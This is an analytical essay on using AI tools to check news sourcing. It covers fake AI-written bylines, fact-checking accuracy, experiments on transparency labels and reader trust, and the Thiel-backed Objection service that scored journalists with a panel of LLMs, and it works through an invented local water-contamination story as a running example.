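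The Mississippi Free Press, a non-profit outlet, published an AI-written column by an author who did not exist. It admitted the mistake and explained that nothing had seemed suspicious until the supposed writer sent an invoice that did not match the name. Wired had caught a purported freelance journalist, Margaux Blanchard, in the same way the year before. A video call and a check of payment details before publication would probably have exposed the columnist. The explanation does more for accountability than silently deleting the column would have, because other editors can learn from it what to check.

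Quoted experts can also be fake. Waugh (2026), in *Prominent art therapist quoted by Vice, Forbes and others is AI-generated*, shows why a web search is a poor test of whether somebody exists. Once several well-known outlets have quoted an invented therapist, a search for the name returns those articles, and software may treat them as confirmation. Contacting the expert's employer or professional body is safer. For example, an email to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, would have revealed that a site called News-USA Today was quoting foundation experts who did not exist. Josh Richman of the foundation wrote on Techdirt in June 2026 that the site had quoted five of them in two months.

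Software can also make the opposite mistake and flag real sources as invented. *HALLMARK* (2026) tests whether models can tell real academic references from invented ones. GPT-5.4 wrongly flagged 28% of the real references from 2024 and earlier, even though its training data should have covered that period. Dana Reyes, the Millbrook resident who buys bottled water, may have left fewer traces online than an academic paper, so a similar check could easily flag her as invented.

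Ordinary editing is not enough to catch invented quotations. In *I wrote The Future of Truth and then found to my alarm*, Rosenbaum (2026) recounts that his book went through five editorial rounds and more than 4,000 tracked changes but still contained 26 quotations that did not hold up. Catching them requires tracing every quotation to its origin, which is a different job from improving the text.

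### How newsrooms and fact-checkers use the tools

Before publication, newsrooms seem to use automated checks mainly on photographs, videos and documents. Brooker's *AP launches verification dashboard for publishers to meet ‘demand for authenticity’* describes AP Verify, a dashboard the Associated Press offers subscribers. It can recognise landmarks, help locate where someone took a picture, transcribe speech, look for signs of AI-written text and alert journalists if a colleague is already checking the same material. These functions help establish where a video comes from, but a genuine video can still mislead viewers about an event. OpenAI's *How news organizations are using AI* reports that AP has used AI to turn thousands of Supreme Court filings into searchable information, and that Politico's reporters use it to analyse public documents.

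Fact-checking organisations mostly check claims that have already been published and are spreading. DeVerna and colleagues mention that Snopes, an American fact-checking site, is testing a chatbot called FactBot. Many organisations publish their verdicts in ClaimReview, a standard format that software can read. Rothermel and colleagues collected about 398,000 of these reviews and found that the number published each quarter has fallen since early 2025. Automated systems often depend on work that people have already done, so fewer new reviews would leave them with less to draw on.

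It is unclear how well these tools work in a newsroom. Dungee (2026) concludes in *Methods for Evaluating AI Tools in Journalism* that researchers have studied how journalists use AI but have given little attention to how newsrooms should evaluate the tools.

### Drafting from documents at Sourcebase News

Sourcebase News, which launched on October 28, 2026, combines AI searches and drafts with checks by journalists. Its founders include Ron Suskind, a Pulitzer Prize-winning reporter, and Glenn Kessler, who spent almost 15 years rating politicians' claims at the Washington Post. Kessler describes two kinds of work in *We're Putting Our Reputations on the Line* (2026).

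For investigations, reporters use Sourcebase's software to search large collections of documents, then report and write the stories themselves. In one of the first stories, Marilyn W. Thompson used documents that were already public to find a little-noticed FBI investigation into threats against Jeffrey Epstein's victims.

The other product is a morning report on what President Trump posted on Truth Social after 9 p.m. the previous evening. AI writes the first draft, using an archive that includes 7,000 videos and 34,000 posts. An editor then verifies the claims, adds context and decides what to publish. The archive can largely settle whether Trump's account posted something, which leaves the editor more time to check whether the post is true.

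Sourcebase News promises to link to the underlying documents in both kinds of article. Kessler acknowledges that "finding a document is not the same as establishing the truth." People lie in sworn testimony, government reports can mislead, and an AI system can misread either.

One good reason to keep an editor involved is that models can hallucinate, adding claims that a source does not support. *GauntletScore* (2026) cites an October 2026 test by the company Vectara in which models summarised a document they were given. The newest models from four leading companies had hallucination rates of 6.5% to 19.2%.

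Links and exact quotations help an editor find such errors but do not prevent them. *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models could back up medical answers with exact quotations. Claude Opus 5 supplied a quotation for 98% of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37% of the claims. News documents may be easier to summarise than medical references, but an editor who only confirms that a quoted passage exists could miss many problems. Sourcebase News is only a few weeks old, and Kessler's account describes its plans more than its results.

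### When only the reporter has the evidence

Thompson's story came from public documents, so other people can search for the same evidence. Many exclusive stories rest on evidence that nobody outside the newsroom can find. In Millbrook, a fact-checking system searching the web could find the mayor's statement and perhaps the town's annual water report, but not the employee's account of what managers knew. Its evidence would therefore come from the officials whom the employee contradicts.

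Whether "no evidence found" counts against a claim depends on how likely the evidence would be to turn up if the claim were true. A confirmation hearing has a public transcript, so if Barrett had made the remark about her children, a thorough search should find it. Suppose an editor thinks there is a 70% chance that she said it, and that a search would miss a real remark only 2% of the time. After an unsuccessful search, the chance falls to about 4%:

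(0.70 × 0.02) ÷ (0.70 × 0.02 + 0.30) = 4%

The employee's claim is different. Even if managers did know about the lead, a web search would almost certainly find nothing, perhaps 98% of the time. Starting from the same 70%, an unsuccessful search leaves the chance almost unchanged:

(0.70 × 0.98) ÷ (0.70 × 0.98 + 0.30) = 69.6%

A verdict of "refuted" would therefore be wrong for the Courier's story, even though the same reasoning is sound for the hearing. The right verdict is "not enough evidence". Software can reach this verdict, but it sometimes does so when the evidence is sufficient. In another of Chen and colleagues' examples, the software gave this verdict on the claim that 52% of Nigerians live in cities because it could not find the exact figure for 2020. Sources gave 53% to 54%, and the correct verdict was "supported".

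Models may also reject unfamiliar claims. In *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers*, Lu and Setiawan (2026) had the model Qwen3-14B judge AVeriTeC claims as true or false without evidence. It accepted 42% of the true claims, but only 13% when they replaced the names of people and places with placeholders. Its overall accuracy hardly changed, because most claims in the collection were false and it rejected more of those. A model could likewise reject a true exclusive, since the events wouldn't be in its training data.

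Lu and Setiawan also tried to give the model only evidence from before each claim. For 54% of 2,513 claims, they found no evidence they could date, partly because many web pages have no reliable date. Across all claims, allowing later evidence raised accuracy from 78% to 84%. Tests that include later evidence can make software look more accurate than it would be on the day a story appears. Testing on new claims doesn't entirely solve this problem, because *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?* (2026) found that models could often check them using older facts.

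One remedy is to let the software decline to answer. *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (2025) evaluated five models on 61,514 claims in several languages. GPT-4o had the highest accuracy, 73%, and gave no verdict on 43% of the claims. For an exclusive story, giving no verdict is often the only justified result, though an editor might find so many non-answers frustrating.

Journalists can make exclusive stories easier to check by publishing documents and explaining their methods. Kessler argues that links let readers follow the reporting back to its sources, even if few will. The Courier could publish the text of Hahn's email, explain how it confirmed that he wrote it, and say whether the employee saw the lead readings personally or heard about them from a manager. It could also report that it had asked Hahn to respond. These details would help readers judge the quotation and whether the employee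 was in a position to know about the readings.

It would not make the story fully checkable. Publishing the email might reveal who leaked it if Hahn sent it to only a few people. A conversation may leave no document, which puts the reporter at a disadvantage with a company such as Objection that ranks kinds of evidence. When the Courier says it has seen proof of the employee's job, outsiders still have to take its word for it.

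Some evidence may become public later, and the verdict on a claim can change. Lu and Setiawan recall that Facebook treated the claim that COVID-19 came from a laboratory as false in April 2020 and removed posts that repeated it, but allowed them again in May 2021, after the idea had begun to attract serious attention. If Millbrook released its January lead readings, software could check part of the employee's account. Until then, a verdict on the story should come with a date and a note of which records the software searched.

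## Do readers trust news more when its sources are labelled?

About 37% of people worldwide and 25% in the United States trust the news, according to the Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report 2026*, cited by Battelle (2026) in *How Can You Trust the News?* In *Watching the Watchdogs*, Keith Norambuena, Reis Farina and colleagues (2023) note that the 2022 edition put trust at 42% across 46 markets, and that some people distrust the news because they can't see how reporters choose their sources. Labels that describe a story's sources might help with that.

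No published experiment appears to have tested whether automated annotations of a story's sources make readers trust it more or judge it better. The evidence comes from studies of similar labels, most of which journalists or researchers wrote themselves.

More trust is not necessarily better. Jelani Cobb, the dean of Columbia's journalism school, worries less that the public distrusts journalists than that "they do trust other dishonest brokers", according to the Reuters Institute's *These newsrooms are trying to boost trust through transparency. Is it working?* Readers' trust is well placed if they believe well-sourced stories more than badly sourced ones, but most experiments have measured only whether trust rises. Suppose readers rate the credibility of a well-sourced story at 3.4 on a five-point scale and a badly sourced one at 3.0. A reassuring label that adds half a point to both raises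 trust but leaves the gap at 0.4. A stricter label that changes the ratings to 3.2 and 2.2 widens the gap to 1.0, although average trust falls from 3.2 to 2.7.

### What readers can be shown

The simplest label is a box beside the story. Trusting News, a project that advises newsrooms, promotes boxes that explain why journalists covered a story, how they found their sources and how they checked the facts. It also advises newsrooms that use anonymous sources to explain why they grant anonymity and what they do to ensure accuracy.

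Software can describe a story's sourcing without the newsroom's help. ReporterLens' *Analyze any news article beyond the headline* offers an AI tool that breaks down an article's sourcing, evidence and framing, and measures its "structural alignment". That phrase has no standard meaning in journalism, so readers would need a definition to use the result. An outside tool can use only the published article, but it could still help readers who skim, or flag missing information.

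NewsGuard, an American company, labels whole outlets instead of individual stories. Its journalists have rated more than 36,000 news sources since 2018. In June 2026 it launched NewsGuard AI, a chatbot that draws only on the 12,000 sources the company considers reliable. The chatbot costs $6 a month, links to the publishers it uses and shares revenue with them, according to NewsGuard (2026). The company also offers a feature that shows its ratings, such as 15 out of 100 for the Russian state news agency TASS, beside the sources ChatGPT and Gemini cite.

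Some people want such help. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, about one in ten American adults got news from chatbots at least sometimes. Of those who ever did, only 24% found it easy to tell what was true. Battelle, an early NewsGuard adviser who holds shares in the company, tried NewsGuard AI and found a citation for every assertion. But citations can be misleading. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash cited at least one web page in 98% of its responses and GPT-4o mini in 86%, but a model's citation rate did not predict its accuracy.

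It is also unclear how much worse the rival chatbots are. NewsGuard, which sells an alternative to them, reports that the leading models repeat false claims on controversial news topics 35% of the time. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) concludes that the chatbots did surprisingly well on 30 questions about false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. NPR developed the questions with two NewsGuard researchers and analysed the answers itself. The results don't necessarily conflict, because the questions differed from those in NewsGuard's own audits.

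An outlet's rating also reveals little about the sources in a particular story. If NewsGuard rated the Courier as reliable, its chatbot could draw equally on the water investigation and on an article based entirely on the mayor's press release. Vincent and colleagues propose a feed that ranks stories by their range of sources and how well those sources represent the people affected. Such a feed would distinguish the two articles, and it could change what people read even if they never saw a label.

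### Explaining how a story was reported

The Center for Media Engagement at the University of Texas worked with Trusting News, USA Today and The Tennessean on an early test of explanatory boxes with more than 1,200 people. Nieman Lab's *Want to build trust with readers?* (2019) reported that people who saw a box rated the news organisation as significantly more reliable.

The full set of experiments, which Masullo and colleagues published in 2022, was less encouraging. On a mock news site, a box did not make 753 participants consider the outlet more credible. A more prominent box raised credibility among nearly 600 readers of USA Today and The Tennessean. A less prominent one had no effect on 321 readers of three other newspapers, wherever it appeared on the page. Masullo and colleagues concluded that a box has to be very prominent to work, and even then does not work consistently.

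Curry and Stroud (2021), in *The effects of journalistic transparency on credibility assessments and engagement intentions*, combined several features, including details about the author and an explanation of why and how the story was written. Credibility rose for all three article topics, regardless of readers' politics. But Keith Norambuena and colleagues point out that only 32 of the 613 people in the test group, or 5%, interacted with the features. Most of the others were probably reassured just by seeing that the features were there. If so, a badly sourced story with the same features would also seem more credible.

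Readers who look at such boxes don't necessarily find the news more credible. *Designing for Trust* tracked the eye movements of 90 people and found that attention to a box sometimes affected their view of the reporting's ethics, but not of its credibility. The first of two experiments in Koliska's *Trust and Journalistic Transparency Online* (2022) also suggests that current forms of transparency may not increase trust. Earlier work by Karlsson, summarised by Keith Norambuena and colleagues, found that transparency features raised credibility among people who already viewed the news media favourably. Labels may therefore be least effective with the distrustful readers newsrooms most want to win back.

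The type of source may matter more than an explanation of how the story was reported. Jessica Sparks and A.Jay Wagner showed 1,210 Americans routine stories about bridge safety, food recalls and water quality. They varied whether the stories cited public records, academic experts, social media or no source. Readers found the versions citing public records the most credible and informative, according to the Brechner Center's *Study: Citing records in news stories increases credibility* (2025). They rated the versions citing social media no higher than those with no source. Sparks plans to repeat the test with political stories, where readers may care more about whose records are cited.

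This is good news for the Courier if it can obtain the January lead readings. But readers in the experiment knew that the records came from freedom of information requests. An annotation tool might label a source only as "document", which could mean a company brochure or a laboratory report. A label that only counted documents could make a story based on brochures look better sourced than it is.

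Readers may also react to AI itself. *How gender affects sources' attitudes toward interviews*, an issue of a research newsletter, reports that Toff and Simon showed Americans AI-generated news articles and found that readers trusted those labelled as AI-generated less. Listing the sources used to generate the article largely removed this difference in trust. This is perhaps the most direct evidence for listing sources, although the articles were written by AI and readers had no reason to doubt the list.

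Longer explanations can reduce trust while encouraging readers to check sources. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026), a detailed note about the use of AI in writing an article lowered readers' trust, but a one-line note did not. Both notes led readers to check the article's sources more often, especially the detailed one. About two thirds of participants still preferred the detailed note.

### Labels that point out weaknesses

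Keith Norambuena and colleagues came closest to testing automated source annotation. They had people read a story about a concert venue that required proof of COVID-19 vaccination. Some participants also saw labels, presented as an algorithm's analysis, that listed basic facts missing from the story. Others saw unflattering details about its author, such as a record of writing for biased outlets, and another group saw both. The researchers call the author details "source cues", but none of the labels described the people quoted in the story.

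Among 325 American adults, those who read the story alone gave it an average credibility rating of 3.41 out of 5. The average was 2.75 for those who saw the missing facts, 2.54 for those who saw the author details and 2.75 for those who saw both. The differences between the three labelled groups were not statistically significant. The group a person was in accounted for about 14% of the variation in ratings (η² = 0.14), a large effect by the usual standards. Ratings fell by a similar amount in a test with 68 students.

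The effect on ordinary readers would probably be much smaller. Participants watched a one-minute tutorial on the website and were told to pay attention to the labels. Even so, about a fifth did not engage with them, and Keith Norambuena and colleagues excluded these people from the main analysis. The 77 such people in the adult study gave an average rating of 3.36, almost the same as without labels. If all 77 were in the labelled groups, including them would reduce the average drop from 0.73 points to 0.57. If only 5% of readers used the labels, as in Curry and Stroud's experiment, and nobody else reacted to them, the average drop would be less than 0.04 points.

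The story in the experiment was also true, though incomplete. People who saw the labels spent longer on the task and reported being more absorbed in it. Keith Norambuena and colleagues take this as a sign of more critical thinking, and they may be right. But all the labels were designed to lower the story's credibility, and nobody saw a false story, so the results can't show whether readers became better at judging the story or simply believed the criticism. The researchers acknowledge that somebody could use misleading labels to promote misinformation.

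A label that highlights weaknesses in a story's sourcing might have a similar effect. The Courier's story has an obvious weakness to highlight, because its most important claim comes from an anonymous employee.

### Does anonymity make a story less credible?

Duncan, Culver and colleagues tested three features of a political story: whether it named a source, whether it quoted that source directly and what political connection the source had to the story. Each feature had little or no effect by itself, but together they changed how credible readers found the story. An older experiment by Sternadori and Thorson reached the more negative conclusion stated in its title, *Anonymous Sources Harm Credibility of All Stories* (2009).

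The Pew Research Center's *Most Americans see a place for anonymous sources in news stories* (2020) reports that most people accept anonymous sources, but not always. This is close to what journalists' codes recommend, and it suggests readers would want to know why a source is anonymous.

A label that reads "one anonymous source" does not show readers why the source is anonymous. If it lowers their trust in every such story by the same amount, it makes them less trusting without improving their judgement. A label could instead display the story's own explanation, such as an employee's fear of dismissal, but it is less clear whether this would reduce the loss of trust. Software would also have to find the explanation, and models are still weak at identifying such explanations.

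Naming sources can also mislead readers, because people who spread false stories can name reputable ones. Vaccari, Chadwick and colleagues (2025), in *Credibility as a Double-Edged Sword*, describe how Russian agencies spread disinformation about the invasion of Ukraine through copies of Western news sites, including the BBC's. An annotation tool could correctly record that a fake article attributes its claims to BBC News, and readers might take the label as confirmation. To prevent this, someone would have to check that the BBC had reported the claims.

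### Do readers care about a wider range of sources?

Readers notice when a story quotes different kinds of people, but this doesn't seem to make them trust it more. In *Diverse news, diverse perceptions?*, Beckers (2025) showed 987 adults in Flanders articles about rising parcel delivery costs and the capacity of asylum centres. Some articles quoted only an expert or only a representative of a civil society group, and others quoted a mixture of people. Beckers also varied whether the quotes favoured one side or were balanced. Participants noticed a wider range of speakers more readily than a wider range of viewpoints, but neither made them find the articles more credible.

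Some earlier studies that Beckers reviews were more positive. In one, readers found political stories more credible when the stories balanced different viewpoints. Another suggested that quoting both officials and people outside government helps. The benefit may depend on the topic, or on whether readers expect to hear from both sides.

The identity of individual sources seems to matter even less. Paul and colleagues (2022) varied the gender of reporters and sources in three survey experiments and found little evidence that either affected credibility. Many participants barely noticed the sources, despite pull-quotes, which are enlarged quotations meant to draw attention. In the first experiment, only 24% could pick out the source's name from a set of choices, and in the second, 64% correctly identified the source's gender. *Investigating the effects of a physician's race and gender on user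 engagement* likewise found, with 676 participants, that a doctor's gender made no difference to the credibility of news about COVID-19 vaccines, though stories featuring a Black or Latino doctor predicted higher engagement than those with a white doctor.

Beckers's participants noticed the wider range of speakers but did not find the news more credible, so a label that only makes source diversity more visible probably won't raise credibility either.

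Diverse sources are also valuable because residents may have information that officials lack, and because they have a claim to be heard about decisions that affect them. Beckers also found that one-sided articles moved readers' opinions towards the side they presented, but that when an article offered several viewpoints, readers mostly considered the ones they already agreed with. More balanced coverage might therefore protect readers from a one-sided account without making them more open to the other side.

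These reasons also apply to the proposal to rank feeds by sourcing. Ranking doesn't depend on readers opening a label, which is a considerable advantage if only 5% of them do. It could, for example, lead people to stories about a hospital that quote its patients as well as its managers. But experiments that ask people to rate an assigned article can't show whether ranking a feed would have this effect. Researchers would need to compare what people read and learned under different rankings.

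Ranking also hides the tool's mistakes. If the tool overlooks paraphrased residents more often than quoted officials, it may push down stories that rely on residents, and readers will not know what they missed. A reader who sees a label can at least compare it with the article and decide that the tool is wrong. Ranking would also give publishers a reason to add token quotes so that their stories place higher. A distributor that ranks stories this way should therefore tell readers and let them turn the ranking off.

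### Do credibility labels and AI verdicts change what people believe?

Aslett and colleagues (2022) tested NewsGuard's ratings outside the laboratory by encouraging some American internet users to install a browser extension that showed the ratings in social media feeds and search results. They surveyed 3,337 people and tracked the online behaviour of 968 of them. After three weeks, they detected no average change in how much news participants read from unreliable outlets, and they could rule out even small effects on belief in common falsehoods about COVID-19. There were signs that the labels had helped the heaviest readers of unreliable news move to better sources.

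This is strong evidence about outlet ratings, because people used the labels during their normal browsing, but it is weaker evidence about source annotations. Most readers probably already know whether they trust a familiar outlet, but they may not have noticed that a story relies on one official. Annotations could therefore give them more new information, but would also take more effort to understand than a single score.

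Wrong verdicts on individual claims can be harmful. In an experiment published in 2024, DeVerna and colleagues showed political headlines to 2,159 Americans, some of whom also saw fact-checks by ChatGPT. ChatGPT correctly identified 90% of the false headlines, but its fact-checks did not significantly improve people's ability to tell true headlines from false ones, while fact-checks written by people did. Participants were less likely to believe true headlines that ChatGPT wrongly labelled false, and more likely to believe false headlines when its verdict was uncertain.

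Newer models make fewer mistakes, and readers may have become better at interpreting their answers. Uncertain verdicts are still a concern for exclusive stories such as the Courier's, which will often get "not enough evidence". Readers could take that as mild support for the story, or as a polite way of calling it false. A note listing the records the software searched might prevent both misreadings.

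Labels can also affect stories that don't have one. In a test with 5,271 people, Pennycook and colleagues (2020) attached warnings to some false headlines and left others unmarked. The warnings modestly reduced belief in the marked headlines. But the unmarked headlines seemed more accurate to people who saw warnings on other headlines than to people who saw no warnings. Pennycook and colleagues call this the "implied truth effect", because readers may assume that a headline without a warning has passed a check.

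That assumption is reasonable only if somebody has checked every story. Suppose a feed contains 100 stories, 20 of them badly sourced. A tool checks them all, flags 12 of the bad ones and makes no false accusations. The share of badly sourced stories among those without a warning is then:

8 ÷ 88 = 9%

Readers would be right to trust the unmarked stories more than before, when 20% were badly sourced. But if the tool has checked only half of the feed and flags six bad stories, the share is:

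14 ÷ 94 = 15%

A reader who thinks the tool has checked everything will trust unmarked stories too much. The problem would be worse for types of story the tool handles badly, since it would leave more of their weaknesses unmarked.

In a second test, with 1,568 people, Pennycook and colleagues also marked some true headlines as verified. The implied truth effect disappeared and even reversed slightly, probably because readers could now tell that nobody had checked the unmarked headlines. A feed with source annotations could also make this distinction clear by showing them on every story it has analysed, including those with no apparent weakness, and marking the rest as "not analysed".

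## What happens when outsiders use the tools to score reporters?

In April 2026 a start-up called Objection began selling verdicts on news stories to people who objected to them. Its founder, the Australian lawyer Aron D'Souza, led the lawsuit that bankrupted the gossip site Gawker. The wrestler Hulk Hogan brought that suit after Gawker published a sex tape of him. The billionaire investor Peter Thiel, whom Gawker had identified as gay in 2007, secretly put $10 million into the suit. He also backs Objection. D'Souza called the company a "natural extension" of the Gawker case, according to The Intercept's *The Peter Thiel Ally Who Helped Kill Gawker Wanted to Save Journalism*.

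Objection set out to score individual reporters as well as their stories. A reporter keeps her personal score when she changes jobs, whereas everyone at a newspaper shares its poor rating.

### How a complaint became a verdict

Objection opened on April 15 and let anyone challenge any public statement, however old, for at least $2,000, according to SAN's *This startup wants AI to police the media*. The Intercept later found prices of $2,500 and $5,000 on different parts of the site. Customers did not have to be the subject of the story, and under the definitions in Objection's *Glossary*, they did not have to submit evidence.

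The company then notified the author, perhaps by email, WhatsApp or a comment under the article. If the author did not answer within 24 hours, the case went to investigation, as Objection's *What Happens If The Author Doesn't Respond?* explains. An author who did answer could offer a retraction, correction or apology. If the customer accepted, the case ended without a verdict, according to Objection's *Author FAQ*. This is a sensible way to fix a real mistake quickly, but it also gives a reporter without a lawyer a reason to withdraw a true story.

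Human investigators collected the evidence. Objection's *Who are our Investigators?* describes them as former CIA and FBI agents, military interrogators and award-winning journalists, among others. Freund's *Peter Thiel-Backed "Objection" Turns the Gawker Playbook Into an AI Tribunal* adds that some were recent graduates. Objection ranked evidence by its "proximity to the underlying event", with court filings, emails and transaction records at the top and anonymous sources "lacking a traceable origin" at the bottom.

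A panel of LLMs from xAI, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Mistral then assessed the file. The panel could return a verdict of true, false or insufficient evidence, according to Objection's *Objector FAQ*. A verdict in a reporter's favor raised her Honor Index, and one against her lowered it. Objection's *Honor Index* defines this as a long-term reputation score from 0 to 1,000 that reflects accuracy, reliability and good-faith conduct.

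The rules favoured the customer. According to Objection's *Author Notifications & Rights*, the author had to disclose the evidence for the statement, and the panel needed only 51% confidence to decide, which Objection compares to the standard of proof in civil courts. But in an American libel case about a matter of public concern, the person suing normally has to prove that the statement is false. English law is closer to Objection's rule because the publisher has to prove that a defamatory statement is true.

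The panel also seems unlikely to find the evidence insufficient. If 51% confidence is enough for either side, that verdict fits only cases in which the models' confidence is almost exactly 50%.

An author who declined to take part received a default judgment if the customer's case was strong enough. According to Objection's *Declining & Default Judgment*, this would "harm your Honor Index", but its *Author FAQ* assures authors that they are not "penalized by default". These statements conflict unless losing points for not answering does not count as a penalty.

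### The first cases and the closure

In late April, Popular Information's *An oligarch's dystopian scheme to discredit journalism with AI* reported that Objection's own employees had started every case it had publicly investigated, and that it had not publicly graded any real journalist. One model had ruled with 89% confidence that Brigitte Macron, the wife of the French president, is not a man. Other rulings were that sexual abuse had taken place at a Christian summer camp in Missouri and that the podcaster Joe Rogan had not recommended livestock dewormer for COVID-19. These rulings do not obviously favor one political side, but rejecting a conspiracy theory about Macron does little to show how the system would treat a claim from a confidential source.

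Gary Baum of The Hollywood Reporter was the first target of a paying customer. Five years earlier, he had written a sceptical article about Michael Sackler, a film financier and an heir to the drug company Purdue Pharma. On April 21, an Objection employee emailed Baum to say that Sackler had filed a case, and linked to a page with a countdown clock, according to Baum's account in beSpacific's *Peter Thiel-Backed Tribunal Is Putting Journalists on Trial*. Baum replied that his magazine stood by the article, and began reporting on Objection. This seems to conflict with Popular Information's report that staff had begun every public case, unless Objection had not yet listed Sackler's case publicly.

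Another early case suggests that the company did not always follow its own ranking. It challenged Hannah Broughton of The Mirror, a British newspaper, over a report that Amazon employees had to keep working around a dead colleague. The Mirror had taken the claim from The Western Edge, an investigative outlet, and credited it. The Intercept found that Objection's evidence included other articles that had repeated The Western Edge's story, but not the story itself. Objection ranks sources by closeness to the event, so the original story should have ranked above the articles that repeated it.

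D'Souza defended the choice of target by saying that publishers are legally liable for libels they repeat. That is generally true, but it doesn't explain why investigators would leave out the original report, which was the obvious place to find out who had seen what.

Objection took its site down in late May and posted a notice promising a rebuilt service for "an epistemic and primary sourced future". D'Souza told The Intercept that customers had asked for more complex investigations and would pay much more for them. In June he confirmed to Williamson that he planned to relaunch the service after "significant retooling" (*A New Startup Lets Rich People Use AI to Target Journalists*, 2026). *The website putting journalists on trial* (Roush, 2026) reported on June 12 that the company had told Baum it had dozens of cases. Baum was still discussing his case publicly in mid-July, on WBUR's *Objection*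 (2026). It is unclear whether the service has since reopened.

### Is it a better remedy than a lawsuit?

D'Souza argues that newspapers can damage people who cannot afford to answer. The Gawker litigation took ten years and cost millions, while Objection promised a verdict in as few as three days. Viet Dinh, Fox Corporation's former chief legal officer, supports the idea and told SAN that democracy "desperately needs" it.

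The complaint about cost is fair. If a newspaper wrongly accuses a shopkeeper of fraud, the shopkeeper may have a good case but no money for a lawyer, and even a rich person can wait years for a judgment. But $2,000 is a lot for the shopkeeper too, and asking the paper for a correction is free. D'Souza told Baum that his ideal customer was someone like Sackler, with "low distribution but high wealth", meaning a rich person without a large following. If the new version of Objection concentrates on customers who will pay more, the argument that it makes justice affordable will be even weaker.

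Some of the rules that slow a lawsuit also protect the people involved. A court decides who may sue and what evidence the other side must hand over, and in most American states a person has between one and three years to sue for libel. Sackler challenged an article after five years, when a reporter may no longer have her notes or be able to reach her sources. Dawes (2026), in *Peter Thiel is building a parallel justice system*, objects that such a company holds people to account outside democratic institutions. A reporter can't vote out its managers or ask a legislature to change its rules.

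D'Souza also argues that AI is a better judge because it does not get tired or favour attractive defendants. He cites a paper by two University of Chicago legal scholars in which an AI model followed precedent 99% of the time in one test, compared with 61% for human judges. But the scholars reject the conclusion that the model was the better judge. They write that it "made decisions like law students", while human judges sometimes depart from a rule when following it would have bad results.

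Even a perfect score on that test would be little evidence of how well Objection works, because applying precedent means fitting a rule to facts that somebody has already established. Objection's panel has to establish the facts itself, such as whether a manager saw a laboratory report in January.

Objection also claimed that using different models "cancels blind spots". This can work if the models make different mistakes. For example, if five models are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority will be right 94% of the time. But all five read the same file. If the reporter has kept her source's identity out of it, they all lack the same evidence, and a unanimous vote may be no more reliable than one model's answer.

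### Can reporters test claims as scientists do?

D'Souza objects most to anonymous sources. He calls them "one of the greatest power asymmetries" in the modern world, because a person can damage somebody's reputation without answering for it. He argues that science does not rely on anonymous sources and that scientists submit to peer review, so journalists should accept outside checks too. Salon's *Thiel-backed AI project to block bad press looks like a bust* reports his suggestion that information should not count if nobody can name its source.

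He has a point that readers cannot question an anonymous source they doubt, whereas scientists can repeat an experiment they doubt. Some sources do use anonymity to attack a rival, and reporters can be too willing to let them.

The comparison with science is still weak. Reporters mostly cover events that happened once and can't be repeated, but they can look for independent evidence, such as a second witness or an email from the time, as historians do. Science doesn't always require names either. Medical researchers routinely withhold their patients' identities, and many journals keep peer reviewers anonymous so that they can criticise powerful colleagues.

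Objection itself used anonymity for a similar reason. The investigator in the Mirror case appeared only as an "anonymous investigator", and D'Souza explained that a rich and powerful person might otherwise try to bribe the investigator. He promised to publish the name when the case ended. By taking this sensible precaution, Objection accepted that anonymity can protect the search for truth from someone with money. An employee who exposes her managers may need that protection for the rest of her career.

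His request for more openness about evidence is easier to accept. He told The Intercept that its article would include only a small part of what he had said, and asked why readers could not have the rest. TechCrunch published its full interview with him, as *Full transcript*, because his proposal "centers on transparency and accountability". Data journalists already publish their code and datasets. Neither practice does any harm when the source has agreed to be named.

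D'Souza proposed that reporters upload a confidential source's identifying information to Objection's AI, which could then certify that it had verified the source. This would address one valid complaint, that only the newsroom can confirm the person exists. But a whistleblower would have to trust a company whose customers may include her employer, and the upload would create another record of who she is. The certificate also wouldn't show that the source was telling the truth.

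### How a true report can lose to a denial

The invented example of the Courier's story about Millbrook's water illustrates the effect of ranking evidence. Suppose managers had known about high lead readings since January, as the story claims, and Paul Hahn, the water department's director, pays to challenge that claim. The anonymous employee who made it had also given the Courier Hahn's February email about not telling residents.

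A simple scoring system might give five points for a document, three for a statement from a named person, one for an anonymous statement and none for anything the investigators can't verify. These numbers are invented, but their order follows Objection's preference for documents and named sources.

| Evidence | For Hahn | For the Courier |
|---|---|---|
| Hahn's signed statement that he first saw high readings in March | 3 | |
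| The mayor's statement on the record that managers had not known | 3 | |
| The town's latest annual water report, which shows no problem | 5 | |
| The employee's account | | 1 |
| Hahn's email, retyped to protect the employee | | 0 |
| Total | 11 | 1 |

The Courier has one point out of 12, or 8%, and loses. If it submits the original email, which might reveal the leaker, it gets five more points but still has 6 out of 17, or 35%. A careful investigator would notice that the annual report covers the previous year and exclude it. Each side would then have six points, putting the Courier at 50%, just short of the 51% that a reporter with the burden of proof would need.

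The employee could try to strengthen the case by testifying. Objection's *Evidence & Standards* allows first-hand testimony through a "structured voice deposition", but Objection's rules against abuse prohibit anonymous participation. So the employee, who is the best witness, could help only by giving up the anonymity the Courier had promised.

LLMs do not have to add up points like this, and a good model might account for Hahn's reason to deny the claim. Objection advertised "Bayesian reasoning", which means estimating how much more likely each piece of evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false. This gives quite a different result from a fixed ranking.

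Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 30% chance that managers knew. Officials would probably deny it either way, perhaps 90% of the time if it were true and 95% if it were false, so their denial lowers the chance only to 29%. Now suppose the outsider thinks an employee with access to the readings is ten times as likely to give this account if it is true as if it is false. The chance rises to 80%. An outsider with less confidence in the Courier's checks might use three instead of ten and end up at 55%.

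These numbers are also guesses, but they show why a named official's statement should not automatically count for more than an anonymous employee's. The name tells readers who is accountable for the statement, but a predictable denial is uninformative even with a name attached.

### Doubting a claim and penalising a reporter

A reader can fairly be only 55% confident, or even less, because the Courier knows who the employee is and the reader doesn't. As with other exclusive stories, the honest verdict may be "insufficient evidence".

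A lower Honor Index is a different kind of judgement, because it implies that the reporter did something wrong. She might have invented the employee, changed the quotation, failed to check whether the employee had access to the readings, or promised anonymity to somebody who faced no risk. Each of these faults needs its own evidence. Her refusal to name the employee is not evidence of any of them, since honest and dishonest reporters would both refuse.

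Objection asks authors for "contact verification for sources", according to its page on responding to an objection. A reporter who keeps a promise of anonymity, as SPJ's guidance requires, could therefore lose points on a scale meant to measure good faith.

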